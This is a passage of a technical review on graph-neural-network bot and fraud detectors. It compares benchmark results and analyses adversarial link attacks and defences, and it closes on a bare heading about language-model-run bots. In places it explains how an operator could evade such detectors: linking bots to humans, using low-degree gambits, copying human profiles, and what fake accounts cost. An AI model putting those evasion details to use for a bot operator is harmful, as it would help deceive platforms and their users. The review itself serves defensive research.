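Zhuo and colleagues compared methods on four fraud datasets, using 40% of the labels for training. The table gives the AUC for each dataset and, for T-Social, the macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the fraudulent and genuine classes.

| Model | YelpChi | Amazon | T-Finance | T-Social | T-Social, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.598 | 0.837 | 0.933 | 0.760 | 0.469 |
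| GraphSAGE | 0.894 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.750 |
| GPR-GNN | 0.829 | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.828 | 0.492 |
| FAGCN | 0.742 | 0.950 | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| CARE-GNN | 0.762 | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.789 | 0.519 |
| BWGNN | 0.905 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.841 |
| PMP | 0.940 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.953 |

GraphSAGE, whose only adaptation to mixed neighbourhoods is to keep an account's own representation separate from its neighbours', beats CARE-GNN on all four datasets and GPR-GNN on three. On T-Social, labelling every account genuine would give a macro F1 of 0.49, so the GCN and GPR-GNN were almost useless there at the threshold used, despite their respectable AUCs.

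PMP gained most on T-Social. On the other three datasets, Zhuo and colleagues added its parts to GraphSAGE one at a time. On YelpChi, separate weights for each class of neighbour raised the AUC from 0.894 to 0.932, and PMP's two other refinements raised it to 0.940. On T-Finance, the separate weights raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

Some of PMP's advantage may come from knowing the neighbours' labels. In YelpChi, 91% of the reviews linked to a fake review by a shared author are also fake, so one labelled review is nearly enough to classify another by the same author. A platform that has not yet investigated an author would not have that label.

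### How much of the gain survives a fair comparison?

Researchers who introduce a detector usually also run its competitors, and they have more reason to tune their own model. As a check, the table compares the AUC that different teams got for the same model on YelpChi.

| Model | Zhuo and colleagues | Zou and Cheng | Zhang and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | – | – | 0.774 | – |
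| GCN | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.593 | – |
| GraphSAGE | 0.894 | 0.835 | – | 0.809 |
| GPR-GNN | 0.829 | 0.750 | 0.771 | – |
| FAGCN | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.779 | – |
| CARE-GNN | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.772 |
| BWGNN | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| PMP | 0.940 | – | – | 0.932 |
| The team's new model | PMP, 0.940 | HOGRL, 0.981 | DHMP, 0.918 | MANDATE, 0.947 |

GraphSAGE scores 0.085 higher in PMP's paper than in Lv and colleagues' tests, a difference larger than the lead that most new models have over the next best. PMP scores almost the same in both, so another team has closely reproduced its result. Its advantage over GraphSAGE is 0.046 in its own paper and 0.123 in Lv and colleagues' tests. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what PMP adds over a well-tuned GraphSAGE.

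CARE-GNN's AUC is about 0.16 higher than the GCN's, but it is below GraphSAGE's wherever a team tested both. It also equals the MLP's in the one comparison that included one. FAGCN and GPR-GNN are within 0.005 of the MLP in that comparison. For these three, most of the apparent gain on YelpChi comes from undoing the damage that a GCN does. (Zhuo and colleagues and Zou and Cheng print identical CARE-GNN scores on all three of their measures for YelpChi, so at least one team probably reused existing results.)

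Few of these papers test tree ensembles, which often do well on tables of account features. Zhang and colleagues did test XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but the AUC they report for it is doubtful. On YelpChi and Amazon, it equals the average of the shares of fraudulent and genuine nodes that XGBoost classified correctly. This happens when AUC is computed from yes-or-no answers instead of scores, which usually understates how well a model ranks accounts. On Amazon, XGBoost (0.727) and the MLP (0.730) had a slightly higher macro F1 than DHMP (0.726). On a third dataset, about fraudulent financial statements by Chinese companies, XGBoost beat DHMP on three of the four measures.

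*GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compares methods more broadly, testing 29 models on ten datasets of anomalous nodes under common conditions. Tree ensembles that were also given simple averages of the neighbours' features could outperform the latest graph networks designed for the task. The trees receive an account's own features and its neighbours' averages in separate columns, so they have the same basic advantage as GraphSAGE. The links are still useful in this result, but elaborate ways of processing them add less than the papers proposing those methods suggest.

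The closest equivalent for bots is a study by Hays and colleagues, which found that shallow decision trees come close to the best published results on most Twitter datasets. The study did not retrain HOFA or BotHP, which lead models that don't use links by two to four points, so it is unknown how much of that lead would remain if all the models were tuned equally.

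## Do effective attacks work by mixing neighbourhoods?

Attacks on individual nodes mostly work by mixing neighbourhoods. The most damaging edit is usually a new link to a node that appears to belong to another class. In one experiment, such links cut a two-layer GCN's accuracy on the attacked nodes from 56% to zero. Attacks on a whole network work largely by corrupting what the model learns in training. Experiments that vary the number of layers are too confounded to show whether over-smoothing makes attacks easier.

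### Edits before and after training

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, so the model's weights stay the same and only its input differs. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model also learns from the altered links. A bot that follows 500 people to escape a trained detector is attempting evasion. If the platform later retrains the detector on a graph that includes those follows, they also act as poisoning.

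Attackers try either to make the model misclassify particular nodes (a targeted attack) or to lower its overall accuracy (an untargeted attack). The number of links they may add or remove is the perturbation budget. In most experiments they know the graph and the training labels but not the model, so they train a substitute, typically a GCN, and look for the edits that harm it most, assuming these will also harm the real model. The two standard programs are Nettack for targeted attacks and Metattack for untargeted ones.

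Some attackers can only add new nodes. Song, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations*, consider this realistic for social networks, where creating fake accounts is easier than hacking into real ones.

### Why a link to another class does the damage

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, proved which single edits can succeed against a simple model with two layers of plain averaging, self-loops and no activation function. They assume that a share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The attacker makes one evasion edit involving a target and one other node, the "gambit". The damage is the fall in the target's margin, which is the score for its true class minus the highest score for any other class.

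The first theorem covers networks where h is at least one divided by the number of classes, which is the value random linking would give. In these networks, the margin shrinks only if the edit adds a link to another class or removes a link within the class. An edit next to the target does more damage than one further away.

The averaging arithmetic shows why. Take two classes with values of 1 for bots and −1 for humans, and let the target be a bot with d links. As before, one layer multiplies the value of a gambit with dₐ links by fₐ = ((2h − 1)dₐ + 1)/(dₐ + 1), so a human gambit moves from −1 to −fₐ. A new link to it reaches the bot's final value by two routes. The gambit's −1 enters the bot's first average with weight 1/(d + 1), and the bot's own value has the same weight in the second average. The gambit's −fₐ also enters the second average directly. Ignoring the slight fall in the weights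 of the bot's other neighbours, as the proof does, the link changes the bot's value by:

−(1/(d + 1)) × (1/(d + 1) + fₐ)

If h is at least 1/2, fₐ is positive, so the link always pushes the bot towards the humans. A link to another bot pushes it away from them, so removing one also hurts detection.

Suppose h is 0.8 and every node has ten links. The bot's value after two layers is 0.40, and adding one link to a human lowers it by 0.066, or 16%. Linking one of the bot's neighbours to a human instead lowers the bot's value by only 0.008. If the bot and its neighbours have only two links each, a direct link from the bot to the same human lowers its value by 60%.

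### When a link within the class is the better attack

In a heterophilous network, fₐ can be negative. If h is 0.2, a human with ten links has mostly bot neighbours, so its value after one layer is 0.45, on the bots' side. A link to that human raises the target bot's value by 0.033, which helps the detector. A link to another well-connected bot harms detection instead, because that bot's value has moved to the humans' side.

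According to the second theorem in Zhu and colleagues' paper, if there are two classes and the target and the gambit have ten links each, links within the class become the harmful ones when h is below 0.4. If the gambit has only one link, fₐ equals h and cannot be negative, so linking to the other class does harm at any level of homophily. Nodes with few links suit an attacker because their neighbours have hardly diluted their features.

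Both theorems assume that every class has the same homophily ratio, which is unrealistic when bots are rare. When they are rare, the human mean is close to the network average, so linking a bot to a human mainly dilutes the influence of the bot's other neighbours, an effect the proof ignores. The link's effect still has the same direction as in the first theorem if bots link to one another more than their share of the network would suggest, as they do in most public datasets.

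### What single edits changed in real networks

To test the theorems, Zhu and colleagues allowed Nettack one edit per target on three citation networks and two networks with little homophily, FB100 and Snap. FB100 is a Facebook friendship network from one university in 2005, and the model predicts each user's reported gender. Snap is a network of patents that cite one another, classed by the period in which they were granted. The team drew 60 random targets from each network three times and examined the edits that succeeded against nodes the GCN had classified correctly.

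| Network | Homophily ratio | Successful edits | Added a link | Raised heterophily, by true class | Raised heterophily, by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.80 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 0.80 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 0.53 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 0.13 | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

On the citation networks, every successful edit raised heterophily, and all but one added a link. On FB100, half of the new links joined two nodes of the same true class, but the GCN had misclassified the new neighbour each time. The attack therefore depended on the class the GCN assigned to the neighbour, not its true class. Such an attack would hardly change the plain homophily ratio. Similarly, a bot might gain as much from links to other bots with human-looking profiles as from links to real people.

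The 100% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because Nettack chooses its edits by attacking the same type of model that produced the predicted classes. On FB100 and Snap, almost all the gambits had one or two links and none had more than five, as the theory predicts.

The evidence from the two less homophilous networks also depends on a single attack program, Nettack. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks in 453,000 experiments and found that Nettack was the strongest on homophilous networks but the second weakest on heterophilous ones. With one evasion edit per target on the Squirrel network, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 2% of the targets, compared with 70% for PR-BCD. Squirrel has known data leaks, but the gap was almost as large on the similar Chameleon network. Stronger attacks may therefore choose different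 kinds of links than Nettack does.

One or two edits per node can be enough to mislead a GCN. In *AuditVotes* (2025), Nettack attacked 30 nodes in Citeseer after training, and the GCN's accuracy on them fell from 79% to 53% with one edit per node and to 24% with two. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on homophilous networks, undefended models misclassified 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, depending on the attack and model. This fits the formula, in which each link's influence shrinks as d grows.

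### How much accuracy different models kept

Zhu and colleagues then raised the budget to the number of links each target has, which averages about 77 on FB100, and trained the models on the edited graph. The table shows accuracy on the targets before and after the attack.

| Model | FB100, clean | FB100, attacked | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.1% | 0.0% | 82.8% | 18.3% |
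| GAT | 60.6% | 0.6% | 84.4% | 13.9% |
| GNNGuard | 67.2% | 0.6% | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| GPR-GNN | 56.7% | 2.8% | 82.2% | 21.7% |
| FAGCN | 58.3% | 6.1% | 83.3% | 26.1% |
| H2GCN | 60.6% | 27.8% | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 60.0% | 33.9% | 82.2% | 36.7% |
| APPNP | 58.9% | 36.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| CPGNN | 66.1% | 49.4% | 81.7% | 47.2% |
| H2GCN-SVD | 61.7% | 59.4% | 74.4% | 70.0% |
| MLP | 57.8% | 57.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

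FB100 has two classes, so a model that could no longer tell its nodes apart would still be right about half the time. An accuracy of zero means that the attack pushed every target across the boundary to the other class, just as the value of the bot with 30 human neighbours ended on the human side of zero. Over-smoothing would make all the nodes alike, whether or not the attacker had targeted them.

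GNNGuard gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes and removes some of them, on the assumption that similar nodes link to each other. Under attack, it kept most of its accuracy on Cora, where that assumption holds, but almost none on FB100, where it had been the most accurate model before the attack.

GPR-GNN and FAGCN were both designed for heterophilous networks, yet they did little better than a GCN. Handling a network where most nodes have mixed neighbourhoods is different from resisting links that an attacker adds to a few nodes. GPR-GNN's hop weights, for example, suit the typical node.

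Models that protect a node's own information did better. Zhu and colleagues' third theorem shows that giving a node's own value more weight reduces the damage from an effective edit. For example, in a single layer where the target has ten neighbours and h = 0.75, a new link to the other class removes 17% of the target's margin when its own value has the usual weight of 1/11, but only 7% when that weight is one half.

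APPNP's result is an extreme case of this. The researchers set its teleport probability to 0.9, so at every step 90% of each prediction came from the node's own features. This made it close to an MLP, and its clean accuracy on Cora was ten points below the GCN's.

CPGNN estimates how often each class links to each other class and uses this to combine the predictions for a node's neighbours. H2GCN-SVD combines H2GCN with a defence that keeps only the broad patterns in the table of links, which filters out many isolated added links. It lost only two points on FB100, but its 59.4% is within the margin of error of the MLP's 57.8%. Under attack, the MLP beat every graph model on Citeseer and Snap, but the best graph models kept a real advantage of five to seven points on Cora.

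All the attacks were designed to fool a GCN, so an attacker who knew about a particular defence might do more damage. Zhu and colleagues also calculated certificates, which guarantee with 99% confidence that no set of edits up to a certain size can change a prediction. Most models that protect a node's own information had stronger certificates than the GCN. But even the best average certificate covered fewer than two added links per node, and a bot can add far more.

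Ngo and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the undefended models they tested on homophilous networks, where GraphSAGE resisted attacks best. Among the defended models on these networks, GNNGuard had the lowest error. On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every link, so editing the links could not change its predictions, but it also no longer used the graph.

### Damage at prediction and damage in training

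On Pubmed, Nettack cut the GCN's accuracy on the targets from 85.0% to 5.6%, whether the edits came before or after training. The new neighbours at prediction time were therefore enough to cause the drop.

Metattack works differently. By changing up to 20% of all links, it lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 83% to 32% when the model trained on the edited graph. When the links were edited after training, most models lost less than two points on average across the test nodes. Most of the damage must therefore come from what the model learns. The added links may still mix classes around the training nodes, so that the model learns a poor rule, but mixed neighbourhoods around the test nodes explain little of the loss.

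Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, trace the weakness to averaging. They use the breakdown point, the share of inputs an attacker must corrupt to move a result arbitrarily far. One extreme value is enough to do this to a mean, but a median requires corrupting about half of the values. Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes, made GCNs much more robust. This protects a node whose genuine neighbours still outnumber the added ones. It would not help to detect a bot with ten bot and 30 human neighbours, because the median neighbour is human.

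### Does depth make attacks easier?

All the models in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark had two layers, and the proof of their third theorem needs only one. Attacks can therefore succeed without over-smoothing. Greater depth may still make attacks more damaging, for instance because a node that has crossed to the wrong side of the decision boundary can push its neighbours in the same direction in later layers.

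Several experiments vary model depth under attack. Xie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks*, trained 300 randomly chosen model designs on Cora after Metattack had changed 5% of the links. Deeper models lost more accuracy, and models with skip connections, which pass earlier layers' outputs directly to the final classifier, lost less. However, the designs also differed in how they weighted and combined neighbours. The edits were designed to fool a two-layer GCN, so they may not have been the most damaging ones for the deeper models.

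Song and colleagues tested their model with one to four layers against an attack that adds new nodes to Cora. The model treats averaging as gradual diffusion, and each layer contains many small averaging steps.

| Layers | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 59.1% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 72.5% | 63.6% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 73.5% | 60.5% | 13.0 |
| 4 | 75.9% | 61.9% | 14.1 |

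The accuracy lost to the attack grew with depth, mainly because accuracy on the clean graph rose. Accuracy under attack stayed between 59% and 64%, with no clear benefit or harm from the extra layers. A layer in this model is also not comparable to a GCN layer.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) compares networks with one, two and four layers and finds that certified robustness generally falls with depth. The attacker changes training labels but not links. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) covers attacks on features, and its target on heterophilous networks is still a two-layer GCN.

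None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth. A test that did would need to keep the trained weights the same, vary only the number of averaging steps, design a new attack for each depth, and measure how far the representations converge.

Tests of defences provide some indirect evidence that attacks work by mixing classes. Xie and colleagues also tested DropEdge, an over-smoothing remedy that removes links at random. After Metattack had changed 25% of the links in Cora, DropEdge reached 43.5% and a plain GCN 43.8%. A defence that deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features reached 56.1%, as we would expect if the attack worked by mixing classes. However, if the network was shallow, DropEdge had little over-smoothing to prevent, so the comparison is less informative about deep models.

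In *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025), random links between two clusters of nodes reduce accuracy by mixing classes. The paper attributes the loss to over-smoothing, but this mixing needs no additional layers.

### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in training. At each step, a program changes the graph's links to cause as much error as it can within a set limit on changes, and the model then adjusts its weights to reduce that error. According to *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), other versions disturb the node features or the weights instead of the links.

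Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. The training graph included the test nodes and their links, so a model could in principle memorise the clean graph and ignore any later edit, making it perfectly robust without having learned anything about attacks. In practice, most of the reported gains came from self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those labels. The first model sees the clean graph, so its labels pass on information about the test nodes.

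Gosch and colleagues repeated the tests with the test nodes left out of training. They also designed the attacks against each specific model, which makes them harder to resist than Nettack edits aimed at a substitute. The attacker could make edits equal to 25% of the targets' links but could change no more than half as many links at any node as it originally had. On Citeseer the results were:

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
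|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| GPR-GNN | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| GPR-GNN, adversarially trained | 73.7% | 70.1% |

In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, GPR-GNN had kept only 24% on Citeseer, although that benchmark's budget for each target was twice as large. Its flexible weights evidently help against attacks only if training includes attacked neighbourhoods. The gain also appeared in heterophilous networks such as Squirrel, where the same attack cut the GCN's accuracy from 42.0% to 15.8%, while the adversarially trained GPR-GNN fell only from 37.8% to 33.8%.

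Limiting how many links an attacker can change per node during training affects what the model learns. Without the limit, GPR-GNN trained on the small karate club network learned to ignore nearly all the links, which makes a model robust but defeats the purpose of using a graph. With the limit, the model still used the links, but it trained only against attackers who change up to half as many links as a node already has. A bot that grows from ten links to 1,000 is far outside that range.

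### Can new links change what a node is?

Gosch and colleagues chose that limit partly because larger edits might change a node's true class, in which case the model would be right to change its prediction. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument with the two-class random network and defines a node's true class as the most probable one given its features and links.

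For example, suppose that links within a class are three times as likely as links between classes, and that the features carry no information about class. Each bot neighbour triples the odds that an account is a bot, and each human neighbour cuts them to a third. An account with ten bot neighbours is almost certainly a bot. If it gains 11 human neighbours, the odds become three to one that it is human, so by this definition the edits have changed its class.

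Gosch and colleagues found that, for most nodes, the attack budgets used in the literature allow many edits that change the node's true class. Every graph network they tested also kept its old prediction for some nodes after their true class had changed, which they call over-robustness.

This objection does not apply to a bot, because software still runs the account after it has gained 11 human friends. The ideal classifier in this model is as mistaken as the detector because it assumes that the links formed by chance, when the operator chose them. A platform would want its detector to keep flagging the account, although this would count as over-robustness in the random network.

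The argument is stronger when a link is itself part of the offence. An account that stops moving money for its accomplices may no longer be laundering money, so deleting those transfers can change its class, whereas adding ordinary purchases would not. For accounts like these, limiting the budget to a node's original number of links excludes attacks that a bot's operator can carry out without changing the true class.

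## How far do the attack results carry over to real account detection?

The attack results carry over better to networks where an account can create links on its own, such as follows on Twitter, than to networks where the other side has to agree or where links form automatically. Real operators also know less than the attackers in most experiments do, and a platform can suspend their accounts at any time.

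### What an operator can change

Attackers in the standard benchmarks can usually add a link between any two nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that a real adversary may not be able to do this. A bot operator controls the profiles, posts and follows of the accounts it runs, but it cannot make genuine users follow those accounts. How much this limit protects a detector depends on which links the detector averages over.

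| Network | What the operator decides | What others decide | Does the detector average over links the operator chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, treated as mutual | Whom its accounts follow | Who follows them | Yes |
| Follows, each direction separate | Whom its accounts follow | Who follows them | Only in the average over followed accounts |
| Facebook friendships | Whom to ask | Whether to accept | Only where the other person agreed |
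| Reviews linked by product, rating or date | What to review, when, and with how many stars | Which other reviews match | Only indirectly |
| Payments | Whom to pay | Who pays the account | Yes for outgoing payments, which cost money |

The first row matches the experiments most closely, since the operator can add as many human neighbours as the platform allows.

Fake reviewers do not pick individual neighbours. If a restaurant hires someone to post fake reviews, the restaurant to review is fixed and the rating probably is too, so the reviewer can choose little except the date. Experiments that add carefully chosen links one at a time are therefore a poor model of this case.

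In a payment network, a money launderer can buy from honest merchants to gain ordinary neighbours, but every purchase costs money.

The simulated attacker in *ROBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) knows the graph and the accounts' features, although the paper notes that bot developers control few accounts and have no access to the whole network or the detector's design. A real operator can collect public follows and profiles, but learns about the detector mainly from which of its accounts survive.

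New accounts are cheap. Many platforms verify a new account by texting a code to a phone, and The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the usual price of passing this check at under 30 US cents. The average is 8 cents for Facebook and 10 cents for X, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). The University of Cambridge, whose researchers collected the prices, attributes higher prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

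Passing the check does not guarantee that an account survives. Breuer, Tingley and colleagues (2023) report in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* that Facebook disabled 6.1 billion fake accounts in a year, most of them during registration. If one registration in 50 survived, an 8-cent text-message check would cost the operator $4 per working account. Using that account to follow hundreds of strangers would then put $4 at risk, rather than 8 cents.

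### Simulated attacks on bot and fraud detectors

Three groups of researchers have simulated attacks on bot or fraud detectors:

- Yang, Zeng and colleagues attacked six general graph models trained to detect bots, and accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell by between 1.4 points (GraphSAGE) and 31 points (GAT).
- Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, report a success rate of over 73% against four graph-based bot detectors on Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22.
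- Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, attacked three fraud detectors designed for heterophily, and the share of fraudulent nodes that these missed rose from 22–56% to 41–89% on a network of news articles, but by less than 12 points on medical insurance claims.

Detectors designed for heterophily can therefore be vulnerable to added links on fraud data too, although the damage depends heavily on the data.

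The results on bots are harder to interpret. TwiBot-20 is so sparse that a few added links can outweigh an account's original neighbours. MGTAB is much denser, with about 178 links per account, and should be harder to attack. But Yang, Zeng and colleagues report two conflicting sets of results for it. In one, the six detectors lost between 0.2 and 6.6 points, and in the other between 5 and 34. In the first set, two of the detectors were only 72–73% accurate before the attack, no better than labelling every account human, so their accuracy could hardly fall further.

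All three simulations limit how many accounts or links the attacker can add. Their results do not include the accounts that a platform would suspend during the attack.

### Mixed neighbours or human-looking features?

None of the simulations fully separates class mixing from other weaknesses, though Choi and colleagues come closest. Their attack surrounds fraudulent nodes with new nodes that have their own features. In one variant, the new nodes' features are copied instead from randomly chosen existing nodes, about three quarters of which are genuine.

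| Detector | Fraudulent nodes missed, no attack | Full attack | New nodes with copied features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% | 89% | 78% |
| PC-GNN | 56% | 90% | 78% |
| GAGA | 22% | 44% | 26% |

Ordinary features were enough to cause 30 of the 41 points of damage to CARE-GNN and 22 of the 34 to PC-GNN, both of which filter neighbours before averaging. The damage to both is consistent with class mixing, since the new neighbours mostly resembled genuine nodes. Ordinary features caused only 4 of the 22 points of damage to GAGA, which summarises groups of neighbours separately. Most of the damage to GAGA therefore came from the artificial features, and a defence against mixed neighbourhoods alone would not have prevented it.

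The comparison concerns the neighbours' features, not the fraudster's own profile. An operator who copies a genuine profile changes the account's own features, which would also mislead a model that ignores links. In Wang, Qiao and colleagues' simulation, the detectors flagged fewer than 13% of the newly added bots, which suggests that human-looking profiles help bots escape detection. Yang, Zeng and colleagues changed both profiles and links, so their main results mix the two effects.

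A cleaner experiment would test the same bots with new human neighbours only, with copied profiles only, and with both. Running an MLP alongside the graph models would show how much of the drop in performance came from the links.

### Using the direction of links

A detector can treat the links an account makes differently from those it receives. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Trust in Directed Graphs*, give each outgoing link a weight β and each incoming link a weight 1 − β:

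A_β = βA + (1 − β)Aᵀ

A records who links to whom, and Aᵀ is the same table with the directions reversed. Dividing each row by its total turns the weighted sum into an average. At β = 0.5 both directions count equally, and at β = 1 only outgoing links count.

The tests used citation networks. The attacker could not change the target's own outgoing links, and could make at most as many changes as the target had links. The table gives accuracy on the attacked papers in Cora-ML, both for attacks designed against an ordinary GCN and for attacks designed against the model under test.

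| Model | No attack | Attack designed for a GCN | Attack designed for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| GCN | 89.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| GCN, outgoing links only | 86.5% | 86.5% | 10.5% |
| GCN, weighted directions | 90.0% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| SoftMedian, weighted directions | 92.0% | 87.0% | 84.5% |

SoftMedian, a defence, reduces the influence of extreme neighbours. Using only outgoing links looked safe until the attacker adapted to that rule by changing the links of the target's neighbours instead. Accuracy was usually best with β around 0.7 to 0.8. On a second network, Citeseer, the best weighted model scored 48.0% under the strongest attack, no better than the MLP's 49.0%.

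These experiments test how to protect an honest node from strangers who link to it. Detecting a bot is the opposite problem, because the bot's operator chooses its outgoing links. Suppose a bot follows 30 humans who do not follow back, and ten other bots follow it. If each bot has the value 1 and each human −1, its neighbours average −0.5 when both link directions count equally. With β = 0.8 the average falls to −0.85, so the setting that protects honest nodes helps this bot hide. With β = 0.2 it rises to 0.14, on the bots' side of zero.

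That setting can harm genuine users. Somebody who follows ten humans and has 30 bot followers would get a neighbour average of 0.85, although she never chose those followers. With β = 0.8 her average would be −0.14. No single β suits both accounts, and the type of account is not known in advance. Hou and colleagues allow values below 0.5 for networks where incoming links are more reliable, but their datasets contain no labelled bots. In the public Twitter data, bots and humans have only slightly different mixes of the two classes among their contacts, for both incoming and outgoing links, so using direction there may help little.

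### Limiting what an account can do alone

Even with β = 0.2, a bot can outweigh its followers by following more people. If it follows 300 humans, the average in the example drops to −0.76. A detector can cap the total influence of links that the account made alone by averaging the two directions separately and giving each half the weight. In the example, it would get 0 whether the bot followed 30 humans or 300.

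The cap does not stop an operator from using its own accounts as followers. Links that a genuine person has agreed to are better evidence, but new users and people who mostly read have few of them. A detector that relied on such links would have to judge these users mainly by their profiles.

Giving more weight to an account's own features also limits the influence of its links. In the BotSCL detector, Wu and colleagues varied the weight of an account's own representation between 0.1 and 1 in each of two layers, and accuracy was highest when both weights were 1. Changing the weights shifted accuracy by up to four points on TwiBot-20 and one point on TwiBot-22. They did not test the effect of these weights under attack.

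GraphSAGE's performance fell the least in Yang, Zeng and colleagues' attack on TwiBot-20. They credit its random sampling of neighbours, which can leave out the added links. This protection is unreliable, since the same model lost almost 40 points on Cresci-2015, where the attack added a larger share of links.

A platform could also run a second model that ignores links, and flag an account if either model does. Follows can't change the second model's score. But in a network of 950 humans and 50 bots, if each model wrongly flags 2% of humans, the two together could wrongly flag up to 38 humans instead of 19. Bots with copied profiles would still get past the second model.

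### Robust fraud detectors and retraining

In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a detector meant to repair the network by adjusting its links while learning to classify accounts. Besides classification errors, the training penalises dense links, links between nodes of different classes, and large departures from the original network.

The model reportedly outperformed existing detectors on medical insurance and Amazon data in which both the features and the links of fraudulent nodes had been altered. Because both were altered together, the test does not show which change the model resists.

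Penalising links between classes may remove useful evidence, just as filtering out those links can. The penalty is better suited to fraud gangs whose members deal mainly with one another.

Retraining on attacked graphs made some models much more robust on citation networks, as long as the training included attacks similar to the later ones. Retraining is harder in account detection because the platform has to discover the evasive accounts before it can label them. If it labels them genuine by mistake, the next detector will be trained to treat their behaviour as normal. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested retraining, though both suggest it.

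### What Facebook has observed

Facebook's published detectors use information that outsiders lack, including friend requests that nobody has accepted. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, found that 65% of users are at least 1.5 times as likely to receive a request from a fake account as from a real one, or the reverse. More than a third of users also accept requests from one group at least 1.5 times as often as from the other. Their detector, SybilEdge, uses both whom a new account asks and how those people respond. For the choice of recipients alone, the probability that an account is fake is:

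P(fake) = πF / (πF + (1 − π)R)

Here π is the share of accounts that are fake, F is the probability that a fake account would choose these recipients, and R is the same probability for a genuine account. Suppose 5% of accounts are fake and an account sends requests to ten people, each 1.5 times as likely to be chosen by a fake account as by a genuine one. The probability that the account is fake then rises from 5% to 75%. If all ten are instead 1.5 times as likely to be chosen by a genuine account, it falls to 0.1%.

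A request to a human can therefore count against the bot if other fakes have approached the same person, whereas a human neighbour in a GCN's average cannot. The calculation treats each choice as independent evidence, so it overstates certainty if an account's choices are related.

Breuer, Tingley and colleagues later developed PreAttacK, a detector that can classify an account before anyone responds to its friend requests. In a test on more than a million accounts that joined Facebook in one week, it reached an AUC of about 0.9 once an account had sent and received 20 requests in total. Among new fakes that eventually befriended a real user, the median account had sent 16 requests before the first acceptance, or 29 counting those received. These counts don't give an acceptance rate, since an account can send many requests before anybody answers.

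To change an account's PreAttacK score, its operator would have to influence whom other accounts send friend requests to. PreAttacK also ignores links between new accounts, so an operator cannot improve the score by creating many accounts at once. The number of requests does not count against an account, which protects genuine users who add many friends quickly.

A detector with this AUC would still wrongly flag some genuine users. If the scores of fake and genuine accounts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 that caught 70% of the fakes would also flag 10% of genuine users, who far outnumber the fakes. A platform can ask flagged users to verify themselves instead of disabling their accounts. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, studies how to assess changes to such checks at Facebook.

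For established accounts, Facebook deployed a classifier that uses aggregate properties of a user's friends of friends, which are harder for an operator to control than the account's own links. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, estimate that it reduced abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other methods caught. An older Microsoft study, *SocialWatch* by Huang, Xie and colleagues, also describes features based on an account's position in the network as hard to mimic.

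Breuer, Tingley and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence that operators adapt. They write that sophisticated adversaries tend to respond visibly when a platform adopts a new detection method that users can manipulate, and that they saw no such response to PreAttacK. This supports deliberate evasion, but they do not say that adversaries responded by adding human contacts. They also took their labels from Facebook's other classifiers several months later, so any fake account that fooled those classifiers too would have counted as genuine.

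None of these Facebook systems is a graph network that averages over neighbours, so their success does not show how well a deployed GCN would resist mixing. To test that, a platform would have to follow accounts over time and record when each one added human contacts and how its score changed.

### Bots run by language models

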